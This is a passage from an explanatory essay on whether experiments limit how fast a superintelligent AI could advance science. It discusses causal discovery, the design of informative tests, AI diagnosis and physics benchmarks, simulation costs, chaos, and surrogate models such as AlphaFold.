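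The method's greatest success is a poor guide to how reliable it is. Gunnar Nordström's rival theory of gravity from 1913 was simpler in some ways and also predicted that all objects fall alike, but it predicted no bending of starlight and a shift in Mercury's orbit in the wrong direction. Einstein spent much of his last thirty years looking for a theory that would unite gravity with electromagnetism, again guided mostly by principle, and did not find one.

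### Too many theories in particle physics

Kelly's claim that even much smarter physicists would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider is too strong, though the Higgs boson partly supports it. Peter Higgs and others worked out in 1964 that such a particle might exist, but the theory did not specify its mass, which physicists learned only after finding the particle at the Large Hadron Collider in 2012. Old data can still yield new results, however. Long after a German experiment called JADE stopped running in 1986, physicists reanalyzed its records with better theory to measure how the force that binds quarks changes with energy.

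Reanalyzing existing data helps only if the data contain the answer. In December 2015, two teams at the Large Hadron Collider reported slightly more pairs of photons than expected at one energy, which might have meant a new particle. Theorists wrote more than 500 papers about it. By August 2016, the teams had recorded many more collisions and the excess had disappeared. A careful statistician would have advised doubt from the beginning, but could not have determined whether the excess was real without the extra collisions.

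The shortage is worst in quantum gravity, the search for a theory that combines general relativity with quantum mechanics. Physicists expect its clearest effects at energies about a million billion times higher than the collider reaches. String theory, a leading candidate, may allow 10^500 different kinds of universe, according to one well-known estimate. Picking out one of them would take about 1,660 bits, far less than a webcam records in a single frame. Physicists have much more data than that, but little of it would differ from one of these universes to another.

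AI has made theoretical calculation much easier but has not relieved this shortage. Suvrat Raju, a physicist in Bengaluru, and a colleague collected 50 unpublished problems, each about a day's work for an expert. *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved nearly 90% of them. Its score rose to 49 out of 50 after experts rechecked their answers and found mistakes, according to *Определена отрасль знаний, где ИИ бессилен* (Чанг, 2026), a Russian translation of a *New York Times* article. In the same article, Marcela Carena, director of Canada's Perimeter Institute, says that a perfectly consistent theory can still be the wrong one.

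Theorists are also writing more papers. The Chinese news site 虎嗅网's *数学刚被AI“攻陷”，物理学家会是下一批吗？* (2026) reports that paper submissions in high-energy theory grew by about 30% in a year, after never growing by more than 8% a year in the previous two decades. One researcher has already used GPT-6 Astra to develop a new proposal for quantum gravity, according to 虎嗅网's *数学已被AI 攻陷，物理学还能撑多久？* (2026), but nobody can test it. If systems like this produce consistent theories faster than physicists can test them, untested theories will accumulate.

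### The Einstein test

At an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis proposed a test of what a machine could have done with Einstein's data. He suggested training a language model only on knowledge from before 1911 and seeing whether it could discover general relativity. In *The Einstein Test*, Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues (2026) proposed testing more broadly whether an AI system can independently rediscover known scientific breakthroughs.

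The first attempts to have AI work out later physics from earlier observations have mostly failed. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026) summarises a *Nature* article about them. Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on texts from before 1900. He then gave it descriptions of observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and of Einstein's thought experiment about a lift. One answer suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of photons, but the model usually imitated the language of old physics books without connecting the observations.

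Hla had helped the model a good deal by supplying the lift thought experiment, since choosing it was a large part of Einstein's achievement. The model's failure is still weak evidence about a superintelligent system, because the model is small. The version Hla describes in *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)* has 3.29 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Old text is also scarce. A larger model, talkie, learned from 260 billion tokens, or word fragments, written before 1931, according to *Introducing talkie*.

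Keeping later knowledge out of the training data is difficult. Hla says his standard model's training data included some text from after 1900, so he trained a stricter model. 张 reports that Nick Levine, who built talkie with colleagues, found it could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s. On the forum Hacker News, the user eqmvii listed possible causes, including misdated documents and footnotes added by later editors. Another user, gwern, suggested that libraries may have kept and scanned some old papers precisely because they turned out to lead toward relativity. The selection of surviving papers would then give a model trained on them a hint about which ideas mattered, even if every date were correct.

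Researchers can at least measure some of this leakage. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, filtered 54 billion tokens by date and trained a model with 7.24 billion parameters on them. They then used 2,344 historical events to test the model's knowledge and check whether it included anything from after 1913. Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Chronologic*, tested how well language models represent the years from 1831 to 1930. Models trained only on old text were the best at assigning high probability to suitable answers, but they could not compete with commercial models at writing answers. The models best able to write out a new theory are therefore ones whose training data already includes relativity.

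Disguising a problem can make it harder for a model to recall the known answer. *AInstein*, by Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, rewrites famous discoveries as puzzles without the usual technical terms, though a strong model might still recognise them. Shalyt and colleagues also suggest using artificial worlds whose hidden laws appear in no book.

An experiment with simulated planets shows that even unlimited clean data may not be enough for a particular model to find the law behind it. Sendhil Mullainathan of MIT and his colleagues gave a model data from many virtual solar systems that obeyed Newton's laws. According to 张, the model learned something about the orbits but produced a different, incorrect law of gravity for each system. The data came from a single simple law, so the fault lay with the model. Shalyt and colleagues point out that if AI systems instead learned to find the hidden laws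 of artificial worlds but still produced no comparable theory of the real one, physicists would have reason to suspect that the remaining laws are too complicated to find or beyond the reach of experiments.

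## How many experiments are needed, and how many can run at once

Old data can also leave open which of two things causes the other. Suppose biologists measure two proteins, X and Y, in thousands of cells and find that cells with more X tend to have more Y. They rescale the amounts so that each has an average of zero and a variance of one, and the correlation comes out at 0.6. If X raises Y, a simple model is

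Y = 0.6X + noise,

where X and the noise are independent, both follow a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve), and the noise has a variance of 0.64. If Y raises X, the model is

X = 0.6Y + noise,

with noise of the same kind. The two models predict exactly the same cloud of points on a graph of X against Y. Measuring more untouched cells cannot favour either model, whether the biologists have a thousand cells or a billion.

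Randomising X distinguishes the two possibilities. The biologists let a random number generator decide how much X each cell gets. If X raises Y, a cell with one extra unit of X will have 0.6 units more Y on average. If Y raises X, the amount of Y will not change. It would also stay the same if a third protein raised both, so the biologists would have to randomise Y as well to rule that out.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts such questions into a "ladder of causation". The lowest rung contains questions about what tends to occur with what, and the middle rung contains questions about what would happen if somebody changed something. The top rung contains questions about what would have happened if something had been different, such as whether a patient who took a drug and recovered would have recovered without it. Elias Bareinboim and colleagues proved the causal hierarchy theorem,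 which states that for almost every possible causal system, even knowing every answer on one rung leaves some questions on the rung above undecided.

*Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) cites this work when discussing whether AI scientists could search old data, such as health records, instead of running laboratory experiments. It recommends using the records to rule out hypotheses so that fewer need testing, but concludes that experiments remain necessary.

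Better reasoning does not get around the theorem, because the theorem concerns what the data contain. But it applies to a reasoner that has only the data, and a real system would know other things, such as that effects do not come before their causes. Scientific archives also hold the results of many past experiments, and they may already contain the answer if somebody randomised protein X twenty years ago for another purpose.

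### Assumptions in place of experiments

With an extra assumption, researchers can sometimes tell which of two variables causes the other without intervening. *On the Sample Complexity of Causal Discovery* (2021) mentions methods that assume causes act in a particular mathematical form. One, published by Shohei Shimizu and colleagues in 2006, works when effects are proportional to their causes and the noise is not Gaussian.

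We can see why with two dice. Let X be the first roll, and let Y be the sum of both rolls. Whatever X is, Y exceeds it by one to six with equal chances, so the noise is independent of X. If we treat Y as the cause instead, X must be 1 when Y is 2 and 6 when Y is 12, but it can be anything from 1 to 6 when Y is 7. The noise would then depend on Y, which breaks the assumption that it is independent of the cause. Someone who saw only a long list of X and Y values could therefore tell that X came first. With Gaussian noise this asymmetry disappears.

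The method depends on its assumptions being true. A hidden third variable, or noise that really does grow with its cause, can make it identify the wrong variable as the cause, and more data of the same kind would only make the wrong answer look more certain. A superintelligent system might know enough chemistry to justify the assumptions in a particular case, but otherwise it would have to test them.

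### Ten experiments instead of 999

With more variables, the number of experiments depends heavily on how many variables each experiment can change. *N − 1 Experiments Suffice to Determine the Causal Relations Among N Variables* (Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines, 2004) shows that, for more than two variables, N − 1 experiments are enough to find every causal relation when each experiment randomises at most one variable. For 1,000 variables, that means 999 experiments. The same bound holds for a learner who chooses each experiment after seeing the earlier results.

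A year later, *On the number of experiments sufficient and in the worst case necessary* (2005), by the same three philosophers, allowed each experiment to randomise any number of variables independently. The number needed in the worst case falls to

log₂(N) + 1,

rounded down, which is ten for 1,000 variables.

Each variable gets a number from 1 to 1,000, written with ten binary digits. The first experiment randomises every variable whose first digit is 1, the second every variable whose second digit is 1, and so on through the tenth. Any two numbers differ in at least one digit, so for every pair of variables, some experiment randomises one and leaves the other free to respond.

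The proof assumes that no unmeasured variable influences two of the measured ones, that there are no feedback loops, and that sample selection does not bias the results. It also assumes perfect data. In practice, each of the ten experiments would need many samples, because separating the effects of about 500 variables generally takes at least 500 measurements unless most of the effects are zero. Living cells are also full of feedback loops, and randomising 500 genes at once might kill them.

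Without assumptions, even unlimited experiments may not establish what causes what. Eberhardt's *Experimental Indistinguishability of Causal Structures* gives an example in which the causes remain undecided after exhaustive experiments. He argues that this undermines the view that randomised trials are a gold standard and need no other support. A more familiar problem is redundancy. If two genes in a cell can each do the same job, switching off either one alone does nothing, so an experimenter who changes one gene at a time could conclude that neither matters.

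*Think Twice*, the 2013 reply to Kelly, suggests that a higher intelligence might learn from ten experiments what a lesser one would need a thousand to learn. It gives no derivation, but the theorem supplies a case with almost exactly that ratio. The reduction in that case comes from changing hundreds of variables at once, which requires good equipment as well as good experimental design. The theorem also shows that, in the worst case, no reasoner could succeed with only nine experiments.

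### Choosing the most informative test

Suppose a dairy has eight vats of milk and knows that one is contaminated with bacteria. A laboratory culture takes two days to show whether a sample contains the bacteria. The dairy could test one vat at a time, or mix milk from several vats and test the mixture.

Expected information gain measures how much a test should reduce uncertainty, on average, before anyone knows the result. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy,

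H = −Σ p log₂ p,

where p is the probability of each possibility and the sum runs over all of them. The expected gain is the entropy before the test minus the average entropy after it. With eight equally likely vats, the entropy is three bits.

If one of eight vats is faulty and each is equally likely to be the one, the uncertainty is 3 bits. Testing a single vat has a one in eight chance of finding the faulty one. Otherwise seven vats remain, with an entropy of 2.81 bits. The average uncertainty after the test is 2.46 bits, so the test gains 0.54 bits. Testing a mixture from four vats leaves four possibilities whatever the result, and gains a full bit. Three tests that each halve the possibilities always find the vat, while testing vats one at a time takes more than four tests on average and sometimes seven.

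Prior knowledge can change which test is best. If one vat smells odd and the dairy gives it a 50% chance of being the source, testing that vat alone also gives a full bit of information. This is one way prior knowledge reduces the number of experiments a reasoner needs.

A test with two possible results yields at most one bit, so two cultures aren't enough to guarantee finding the vat. If a culture gives the wrong result one time in ten, it yields at most 0.53 bits, and even the best strategy needs almost six tests on average to be nearly certain. A cleverer reasoner might instead look for a measurement that provides more information. Biologists already do this by giving each group of cells its own DNA label, growing thousands of groups in one dish, and reading all the labels at the end.

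### A test of choosing tests

Medical diagnosis offers direct evidence about how well an AI system chooses tests. In a Microsoft study published in *Science* in October 2026, the company's MAI-DxO system and human doctors worked through 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each case began with a short description. A separate AI model held the full record, revealed findings only on request, and invented plausible results for tests missing from the record. The researchers scored the final diagnosis and estimated the cost of the visits and tests.

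MAI-DxO has one language model play five doctors. According to the Chinese technology publication 字母榜 (2026), in *顶刊给“AI医生”正名*, one keeps a ranked list of the three likeliest diseases, another picks up to three tests per round, and a third argues against the favoured diagnosis. The remaining two watch the cost and check the reasoning for mistakes. The reported results for the difficult cases were:

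| Who chose the tests | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors with reference materials | about 36% | $4,725 |
| GPT-5 alone | 78.9% | $8,409 |
| MAI-DxO | 83.2% | $5,430 |
| MAI-DxO with a budget | 80.9% | $2,241 |

Doctors without reference materials got about 22% right. On 325 more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored about 80% and doctors about 47%.

Lapid (2026), in *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor*, reports that diagnosis cost less when Microsoft's system planned it than when doctors did. This was true of the version with a budget, but the most accurate version spent about 15% more than the doctors. Most of the advantage in accuracy came from the underlying model, GPT-5, which was far more accurate than the doctors on its own. Organising it as a panel added only about four percentage points of accuracy but cut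 the cost by more than a third.

The comparison put the doctors at a disadvantage, since they were mostly generalists and worked alone. Mercer (2026), in *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark*, points out that the study did not include teams of specialists or show whether patients would do better. Still, the budget version was right more than twice as often as the doctors for less than half the cost, which is strong evidence that better reasoning can get more out of each dollar of testing. The study did not measure how long the tests would have taken, and a cheap culture can take longer than an expensive scan.

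### How many rounds

The dairy can set up its three mixtures in advance, using binary numbers as in the causal experiments, and start all the cultures on Monday. On Wednesday the pattern of results identifies the vat. If the dairy waited for each result before choosing the next mixture, it would still run three tests but finish on Sunday.

The shortest possible wait is roughly the number of experiments that must run one after another (the serial depth) times how long each one takes (the latency). If a causal experiment takes a week, running 999 in sequence takes 19 years, and running ten takes ten weeks. But neither plan needs early results to choose later experiments, so with enough equipment either could finish in one week, and using fewer experiments would save money and equipment but no time.

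Sometimes early results do help in choosing later tests. Mathematicians who study "batched bandit" problems have worked out how much is lost by using those results only occasionally. The name comes from one-armed bandits, or slot machines. A gambler has to find the machine that pays best while losing as little as possible on the others, much as a hospital has to find the best treatment while treating its patients. The hospital's "regret" is how many more patients would have recovered if everyone had received the best treatment from the start.

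Suppose a hospital will treat a million patients with one of two drugs. It could give each drug to 5,000 people in a first round, then give whichever did better to everyone else in a second. The first round would reveal any difference in recovery rates much larger than one percentage point. A smaller difference might go unnoticed, and if the hospital then chose the worse drug, there could be up to about 10,000 fewer recoveries among the remaining patients.

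Vianney Perchet and colleagues showed in 2016 that, with T patients and M rounds, the worst-case regret can be held to roughly

T^(1/(2 − 2^(1−M))),

leaving out constant and slowly growing factors. Zijun Gao and colleagues extended the analysis to more than two options in 2019. For a million patients, the formula gives 10,000 with two rounds, about 2,700 with three and about 1,600 with four. A hospital that updated its choice after every single patient would still have a regret of about 1,000. Four well-planned rounds therefore capture most of the benefit of a million.

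This helps the case of those who doubt the experimental bottleneck, because waiting for four rounds may be tolerable even when each is slow. But the hospital knew from the start which drugs it was comparing. In research, the result of one round may suggest what to try next.

### Ways to replace or shorten a test

The online companion to If Anyone Builds It lists six ways to save on tests, each with a condition attached:

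| Approach | What it saves | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Find the answer in earlier observations | The whole test | The records contain the answer |
| Find an equally reliable but faster test | Latency | The fast test agrees with the slow one |
| Run many fast, less reliable tests in parallel | Latency | The tests do not share the same error |
| Combine several tests and untangle the results | Number of tests, and sometimes rounds | The effects can be separated |
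| Build a device that runs experiments faster | Latency, or time between tests | The device itself works |
| Prepare for each of the ten likeliest answers | The wait for an answer | The truth is among the ten |

Many unreliable tests can together give a reliable answer. If a quick test is right 80% of the time and its errors are independent, the majority result of eleven tests is right almost 99% of the time. But if a drug is dangerous only after a liver enzyme has acted on it, and all eleven tests use cells that lack that enzyme, they will all wrongly indicate that the drug is safe.

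The companion's example of preparing for more than one answer is a satellite with two clocks, one corrected for Einstein's theory and one not. In the actual case, an American navigation satellite launched in 1977, engineers instead gave the atomic clock a correction that they could switch on from the ground. They ran the clock without the correction for about 20 days, found that it gained time almost exactly as Einstein's theory predicted, and then switched the correction on. They still ran the test, but because they had prepared for both answers, they did not have to build another satellite afterwards.

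The companion also cites the Human Genome Project, which finished two years early and $300 million under its $3 billion budget. Researchers mapped most of the genome in the project's last two years, after improving their methods. This shows that people can speed up slow work by concentrating on what slows it. But sequencing is unusually easy to divide, because a machine can read one piece of DNA without waiting for the result from another.

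*Think Twice* gives four ways to improve experimentation: running experiments faster, making them more efficient, running them in parallel, and choosing the most useful ones. For speed, it suggests building chemical networks that imitate a cell's processes but run faster. For efficiency, it proposes very small experiments, such as dropping a cell-sized grain of diamond in a tiny vacuum chamber, and sensors good enough to learn from ten cells what now takes a million. For parallel work, it cites a robotic system that tests 1,536 compounds at a time, using 23 billionths of a litre of each, and raises the possibility of warehouses full of such machines.

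Parallel screening is the best established of these, but it hasn't stopped drug development from becoming more expensive. Tomašev and colleagues note that the cost of developing an approved drug in the United States has roughly doubled every nine years after inflation. They name clinical trials as a major reason, and screening more compounds in dishes doesn't shorten the trial of the one that goes into patients.

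### When each step depends on the last

Tomašev and colleagues also object that many discoveries involve long chains of smaller steps, each of which needs its own validation. Suppose engineers must make six genetic changes, in order, to get a bacterium to produce a drug. Each change has ten possible versions, only one of which works, and a test shows whether all the changes made so far are right. Working step by step takes six rounds of ten tests, or 60 tests. If each round takes a month, the project takes six months.

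The engineers can save time by running more tests. Trying every combination of two changes at a time takes three rounds of 100 tests, trying three at a time takes two rounds of 1,000, and trying all six together takes one round of a million.

Better reasoning greatly reduces the number of extra tests needed to save time. If a system could narrow each of the six changes to the two versions most likely to work, it could test all 64 combinations in one round. It would finish in a month, with about as many tests as the engineers ran in six months, even though the bacteria would grow no faster.

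The guesses have to be very good, however. If the right version of each change is among the two favourites 90% of the time, there is only a 53% chance that this holds for all six changes. With twenty changes, the chance falls to 12% and the number of combinations exceeds a million. Long chains therefore remain slow unless the system is nearly always right or can test some of the steps separately.

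### When the right answer is not on the list

Every design so far depends on the truth being one of the possibilities considered. Suppose the dairy numbers its vats from 0 to 7 in binary, so that milk from vat 7 goes into all three mixtures. If the milk is fine but the laboratory's dishes are contaminated, all three cultures will grow bacteria, and the dairy will calculate that vat 7 is certainly contaminated and throw its milk away. A fourth dish with no milk would have exposed the mistake, but a dairy that considered only the eight vats would expect to learn nothing from it.

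In a similar case from the diagnosis study, proposing the right disease mattered more than choosing well among tests for the wrong ones. A patient had been falling for months and had weak legs, bleeding gums and missing teeth. GPT-5 alone focused on nerve disorders, ordered one test after another, and never found the cause. MAI-DxO found that the patient had had stomach surgery and rarely ate fruit. It proposed scurvy, and a vitamin C test confirmed it, 字母榜 reports.

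That supports the view that better reasoners need fewer experiments, since scurvy was already in the textbooks. Research is harder when the missing possibility is not in any book. A careful system could reserve some probability for "none of the above" and raise it when results fit all its theories badly. It could also use some tests as checks, like the empty dish. With these precautions it would learn that something was wrong, but it might need further rounds of experiments to find out what.

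*Think Twice* cites wartime work on the atomic bomb as an example of rapid progress. The work also shows the value and limits of preparing for several answers. In 1943 physicists at Los Alamos planned a bomb that would fire one piece of plutonium into another, basing the design on tiny samples made in a cyclotron. In April 1944 they measured plutonium from a reactor and found that its atoms split spontaneously so often that the bomb would blow itself apart before it could explode properly. A small group had already been studying a design that squeezed the plutonium with explosives, and the laboratory reorganised itself around that one. The new bomb was ready to test in July 1945. The chemist Glenn Seaborg had suggested that reactors would produce the troublesome kind of plutonium, so a better reasoner might have changed course sooner, but finding out how often it split still required making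 some and measuring it.

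## What limits an accurate simulation

With enough computing power, the Los Alamos physicists might have calculated how often plutonium splits instead of measuring it. Some people who doubt that experiments are a bottleneck make this argument about science in general. Physicists already know the laws that govern ordinary matter, and the laws are short enough to write on a postcard. On this view, a big enough computer could calculate the result of any experiment in chemistry, biology or engineering, and people run experiments only because experiments take fewer resources than the calculation.

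titotal, the physicist who disputed the three-frame claim, accepts that an AI with internet access could look up every law it needs for practical purposes. But knowing a law is very different from being able to calculate with it. Computing time is limited, small errors sometimes grow until they ruin a prediction, and nobody knows the exact state of most real objects.

### Calculating a band gap

titotal's example is the band gap of a semiconductor, a range of energies that no electron in the material can have. The width of the gap affects the colour of an LED and the light a solar cell can absorb. In theory, physicists can calculate it from Schrödinger's equation, the basic law for electrons in quantum mechanics. The trouble is that electrons repel each other, so the equation has to describe all of them together. Its solution, the wavefunction, gives a number for every possible arrangement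 of the electrons. On a grid with K points in each direction, N electrons have

K^(3N)

possible arrangements. Table salt has 28 electrons for each pair of sodium and chlorine atoms. With ten grid points in each direction, a computer would have to store 10^84 numbers, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

titotal also gives titanium dioxide, the pigment in white paint, 1,000 electrons in its unit cell, the small block that repeats to make the crystal. That is far too many. In rutile, its most common form, the cell contains two titanium atoms with 22 electrons each and four oxygen atoms with eight each, or 76 in all. The correction reduces the number of entries from 10^3000 to 10^228, which is still hopeless.

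Physicists therefore use approximations. The most popular method, density functional theory (DFT), replaces the wavefunction with the electron density, the average number of electrons around each point in space. On the same grid the density takes only 1,000 numbers, however many electrons there are. DFT finds the lowest possible energy of the electrons, E₀, by trying different densities ρ:

E₀ = the minimum over ρ of (V[ρ] + F[ρ]).

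V[ρ], the energy from the pull of the atomic nuclei on the electrons, is easy to calculate. F[ρ] is the energy from the electrons' motion and their effects on each other. F is the same for every molecule and material, but nobody has a usable exact formula for all of it, so physicists approximate part of it.

The simplest common approximation, LDA, treats the electrons near each point as part of a uniform cloud, and often gives less than half the true band gap. The GW method represents the electrons' effects on each other more accurately, but its cost grows as N⁴ instead of N³. titotal assumes that a computer with 128 processor cores takes one minute to run LDA for 100 outer electrons, and that the two methods otherwise cost the same:

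| Outer electrons | LDA | GW |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 1.7 hours |
| 1,000 | 17 hours | 2 years |
| 10,000 | 2 years | 19,000 years |

The best version of GW in titotal's comparison was still wrong by 7% for calcium oxide, 8% for diamond and 11% for zinc oxide. No current method can guarantee an error below 1% for every material.

A superintelligent system might find better methods, as physicists did when they developed versions of GW whose computing time grows as N³. On titotal's simplified assumptions, these would cut the 19,000 years to two, the same as LDA. In practice, GW still takes longer than LDA for the same material. titotal replies that mathematics limits how accurate any method can be in a given time, and that nobody can assume the limit is far away.

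### Worst cases and typical cases

The calculation is not necessarily hard just because the wavefunction has 10^84 entries. A thousand coins can land in 2^1000 ways, but "all heads" describes one of those ways completely. If the 28 electrons in salt did not interact, a computer could describe each with 1,000 numbers, or 28,000 in total. Real electrons do interact, but their wavefunctions may still have short descriptions. In 2020 David Pfau and colleagues at DeepMind used a neural network called FermiNet to represent the wavefunctions of molecules with up to 30 electrons. The network needed no examples to learn from, because the true wavefunction of a molecule at rest has the lowest energy of all the possible ones. The computer adjusted the network until the energy stopped falling.

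Better evidence of difficulty comes from complexity theory, which studies how quickly the work needed to solve a problem grows with its size. In *Computational Complexity of interacting electrons and fundamental limitations of Density Functional Theory*, Schuch and Verstraete (2007) proved that a fast and accurate formula for F would make every problem in a class called QMA easy. QMA contains problems whose answers a quantum computer can check quickly but probably can't always find quickly. It includes many famous scheduling and routing problems that computer scientists have failed to solve efficiently for decades, so such a formula almost certainly does not exist.

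Schuch and Verstraete's proof uses the Hubbard model, in which electrons hop between the points of a grid. *Quantum computing in the second quantum century* (2025) calls the two-dimensional version a simplified caricature of certain superconductors. Schuch and Verstraete added a separate magnetic field at each point. By choosing the strength and direction of every field, they could encode any problem in QMA so that the electrons' lowest energy gave the answer.

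Schuch and Verstraete's proof relies on magnetic fields chosen to encode a hard puzzle, which real crystals do not contain. It also requires the error to shrink as the number of electrons grows, while chemists can usually accept a fixed error, and they call density functional theory highly successful in practice. If even a quantum computer could not find a material's lowest-energy state quickly, the material would probably not settle into that state quickly either, much as the atoms in glass get stuck before they can form a crystal. A simulation would then not need to find that state, because it only has to predict what the material actually does.

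One famous hard case turned out to be easier than many researchers expected. Some bacteria turn nitrogen from the air into ammonia using an enzyme whose active part, the FeMo-cofactor, contains seven iron atoms and one molybdenum atom. The cofactor's electrons can arrange themselves in so many ways that it became a standard target for quantum computers. In December 2025, *Can AI Predict the Quantum Universe?* listed it among the problems that the best ordinary computers could not solve. A month later, Zhai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Classical computational simulation of the FeMo-cofactor model to chemical accuracy*, used ordinary computers to estimate the lowest energy of the standard model of the cofactor. Their estimated uncertainty was about 1 kilocalorie per mole, the usual threshold for "chemical accuracy", while an earlier attempt had an error of about 63 kilocalories per mole.

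The researchers succeeded by realising that the electrons have at least 78,750 competing arrangements, but each one is fairly simple. They used hundreds of quick calculations to rank the candidates, then applied slower methods to the best. Several arrangements were too close in energy to tell which is lowest. The model also omits the surrounding protein's movements, which the researchers examined separately with a simpler procedure.

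*The Price of Quantum Advantage in Computational Chemistry* (Koh, Gratsea and colleagues, 2026) compared the costs of using quantum and classical computers for seven chemical systems. Even at an optimistic $7,000 per hour for a whole quantum computer, classical computers were cheaper for six of the systems. For the seventh, the FeMo-cofactor, the cheaper option depended on the classical method used. These results support the view that a better reasoner would get more out of existing computers, since the advance came mainly from understanding the problem differently.

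### When small errors grow

In a chaotic system, a tiny difference at the start grows into a large one. Suppose the error in a weather forecast doubles every T days. Making the starting measurements f times as accurate extends the forecast by

T × log₂(f)

days. If errors double every 1.5 days, measurements ten times as accurate add about five days, and measurements a million times as accurate add about 30.

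*Horizontal resolution impact on short- and long-range forecast error* (Buizza, 2010) reports that estimates of how long a forecast error takes to double have fallen. The first estimate, in 1966, was five days. For forecasts from the winter of 2000–01, the doubling time was between 1.1 and 1.5 days during the first two days of the forecast. One reason for the drop is that newer models include more of the small, quickly changing weather.

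Even 30 days is probably an overestimate. *Why Can't We Predict the Weather More Than 2 Weeks in Advance?* (2019) explains that errors grow faster at smaller scales, so each improvement in detail extends the forecast by less than the last. If the first halving of the error added four days, and each later halving added half as many days as the one before, the total gain could never exceed eight days. Zhang, Sun and colleagues estimated in *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* that forecasts were useful for about ten days and that measurements ten times as accurate would add at most five days. In one test, they ran the same model from two starting states that differed by a tenth of the usual measurement error. Fifteen days later, the two forecasts were about as different from each other as from the real weather.

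Recent experiments with an AI weather model give some reason to doubt the two-week limit. Google DeepMind's GraphCast was trained on weather records from 1979 to 2015. In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) ran it from 732 starting times in 2020 and repeatedly adjusted the starting states to bring the forecasts closer to the actual weather. The adjustments cut the error at ten days by 86% on average. In a smaller set of longer runs, the forecasts still had some skill after 33 days.

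Forecasters cannot use this method directly, because it requires knowing the later weather. The adjusted starting states reduced a second AI model's error by at most 21%, much less than they reduced GraphCast's, so part of the adjustment must have compensated for GraphCast's own faults. This version of GraphCast divides the world into squares about 110 kilometres wide, which are too large to represent thunderstorms, where errors grow fastest. The result shows that large weather patterns may be predictable for longer than meteorologists thought, if somebody can find the right starting state in time.

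Chaos affects much smaller systems as well. *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023) calculates that uncertainty about a pinball's position grows about fivefold each time the ball hits a round bumper. Twelve bounces multiply it by about 240 million, so an uncertainty the width of an atom grows to 2.4 centimetres. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) concludes that chaos limits some abilities no matter how intelligent a system is.

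Skilled pinball players can keep the ball in play without predicting twelve bounces. They catch it on a flipper and send it up ramps that bring it back. In a comment on *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* on LessWrong, a reader quotes gwern as saying that professionals can play for days without losing a ball. According to another comment, fast corrections can replace accurate predictions. In a fusion reactor, for example, the hot gas is chaotic, but control systems can respond before it escapes. Corrections work only when they can be made in time. A doctor can adjust a drip every few minutes, but can't adjust a pill after the patient has swallowed it.

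Often people need only an average. A simulation can estimate water's boiling point even though nobody can predict the path of one water molecule for long. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) has issued seasonal forecasts since 1997, which can indicate that a summer will probably be warm without giving the weather on 14 July. Chaos is also a weak argument for the experimental bottleneck because it affects experiments too. If two pinballs were launched as similarly as possible, their paths would soon diverge.

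### Facts about one particular object

The laws of physics describe how a system changes but not what state it is in now. If somebody hands titotal a block of silicon and asks for its band gap, the answer depends on the temperature, the pressure, the impurities and whether the atoms form a regular crystal. Impurities matter even more for the block's conductivity. At room temperature, silicon with one phosphorus atom for every five million silicon atoms has about a million times as many free electrons as pure silicon. Nobody could calculate the block's conductivity accurately without first finding out what was in it.

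titotal also imagines an AI that has to guess a password and finds a note explaining that it is the name of the owner's first cat. The owner's parents had adopted the cat from somebody else, who had presumably named it. Even a perfect understanding of the family would reveal almost nothing about the name.

A simulation of a drug's effects can be wrong if it lacks facts about the particular patient. The painkiller codeine works mainly because a liver enzyme turns it into morphine, and between 5% and 10% of Europeans have little or no working enzyme. A perfect simulation of an average patient would wrongly predict that codeine would relieve these people's pain. A genetic test can identify most of them from a single sample, without giving them the drug.

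Engineers can avoid some of these unknowns by controlling what they start with. Chip manufacturers buy silicon with less than about one foreign atom in a billion, then add known amounts of the impurities they want. This lets them simulate a chip much more reliably than a doctor can simulate a patient, whose body isn't made to a specification.

### Predicting a shape without simulating the folding

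A system can also avoid a long calculation by learning from cases with known answers. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, is the best-known example.

A protein begins as a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids and folds into a shape that largely determines what it does. In his Nobel lecture, *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI*, Hassabis (2024) cites an estimate that a typical protein could take 10^300 shapes. Trying them all would take longer than the age of the universe, yet real proteins fold within milliseconds. This puzzle, known as Levinthal's paradox, suggests that forces within the chain guide it towards its final shape. A computer could in principle simulate those forces, but each step of such a simulation usually covers about two millionths of a billionth of a second, so simulating one millisecond of folding would take about 500 billion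 steps.

AlphaFold predicts a protein's final shape without simulating the folding motion. It compares the protein's amino acid sequence with those of related proteins from other species. If two amino acids tend to change together, they are probably in contact in the folded protein, because a change in one often has to make up for a change in the other. AlphaFold combines these clues with patterns from known structures. By 2020 its average error was smaller than the width of an atom, and DeepMind has since used it to predict the structures of about 200 million proteins.

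AlphaFold 2 learned from about 170,000 protein structures that biologists had measured over several decades, often spending years on one. That supports Kelly's claim that a model depends on slow physical work. But AlphaFold 2 has made more than a thousand predictions for each of those measurements, and each new prediction takes seconds. It predicts a single still shape, while real proteins move and change shape as they interact with other molecules.

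AlphaFold is a surrogate model, a fast learned model that imitates a slow simulation or a set of measurements. Chip designers use surrogates to imitate simulations, and Nvidia has described one that estimates in three seconds, with 94% accuracy, what a conventional program calculates in three hours. One computer running the conventional program would need more than three years to compare 10,000 designs. The surrogate could rank them in about eight hours, and the conventional program could check the best ten in another 30 hours. A mistake in the ranking might exclude a good design, but the slower check would catch most of the bad ones.

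### Hassabis's conjecture

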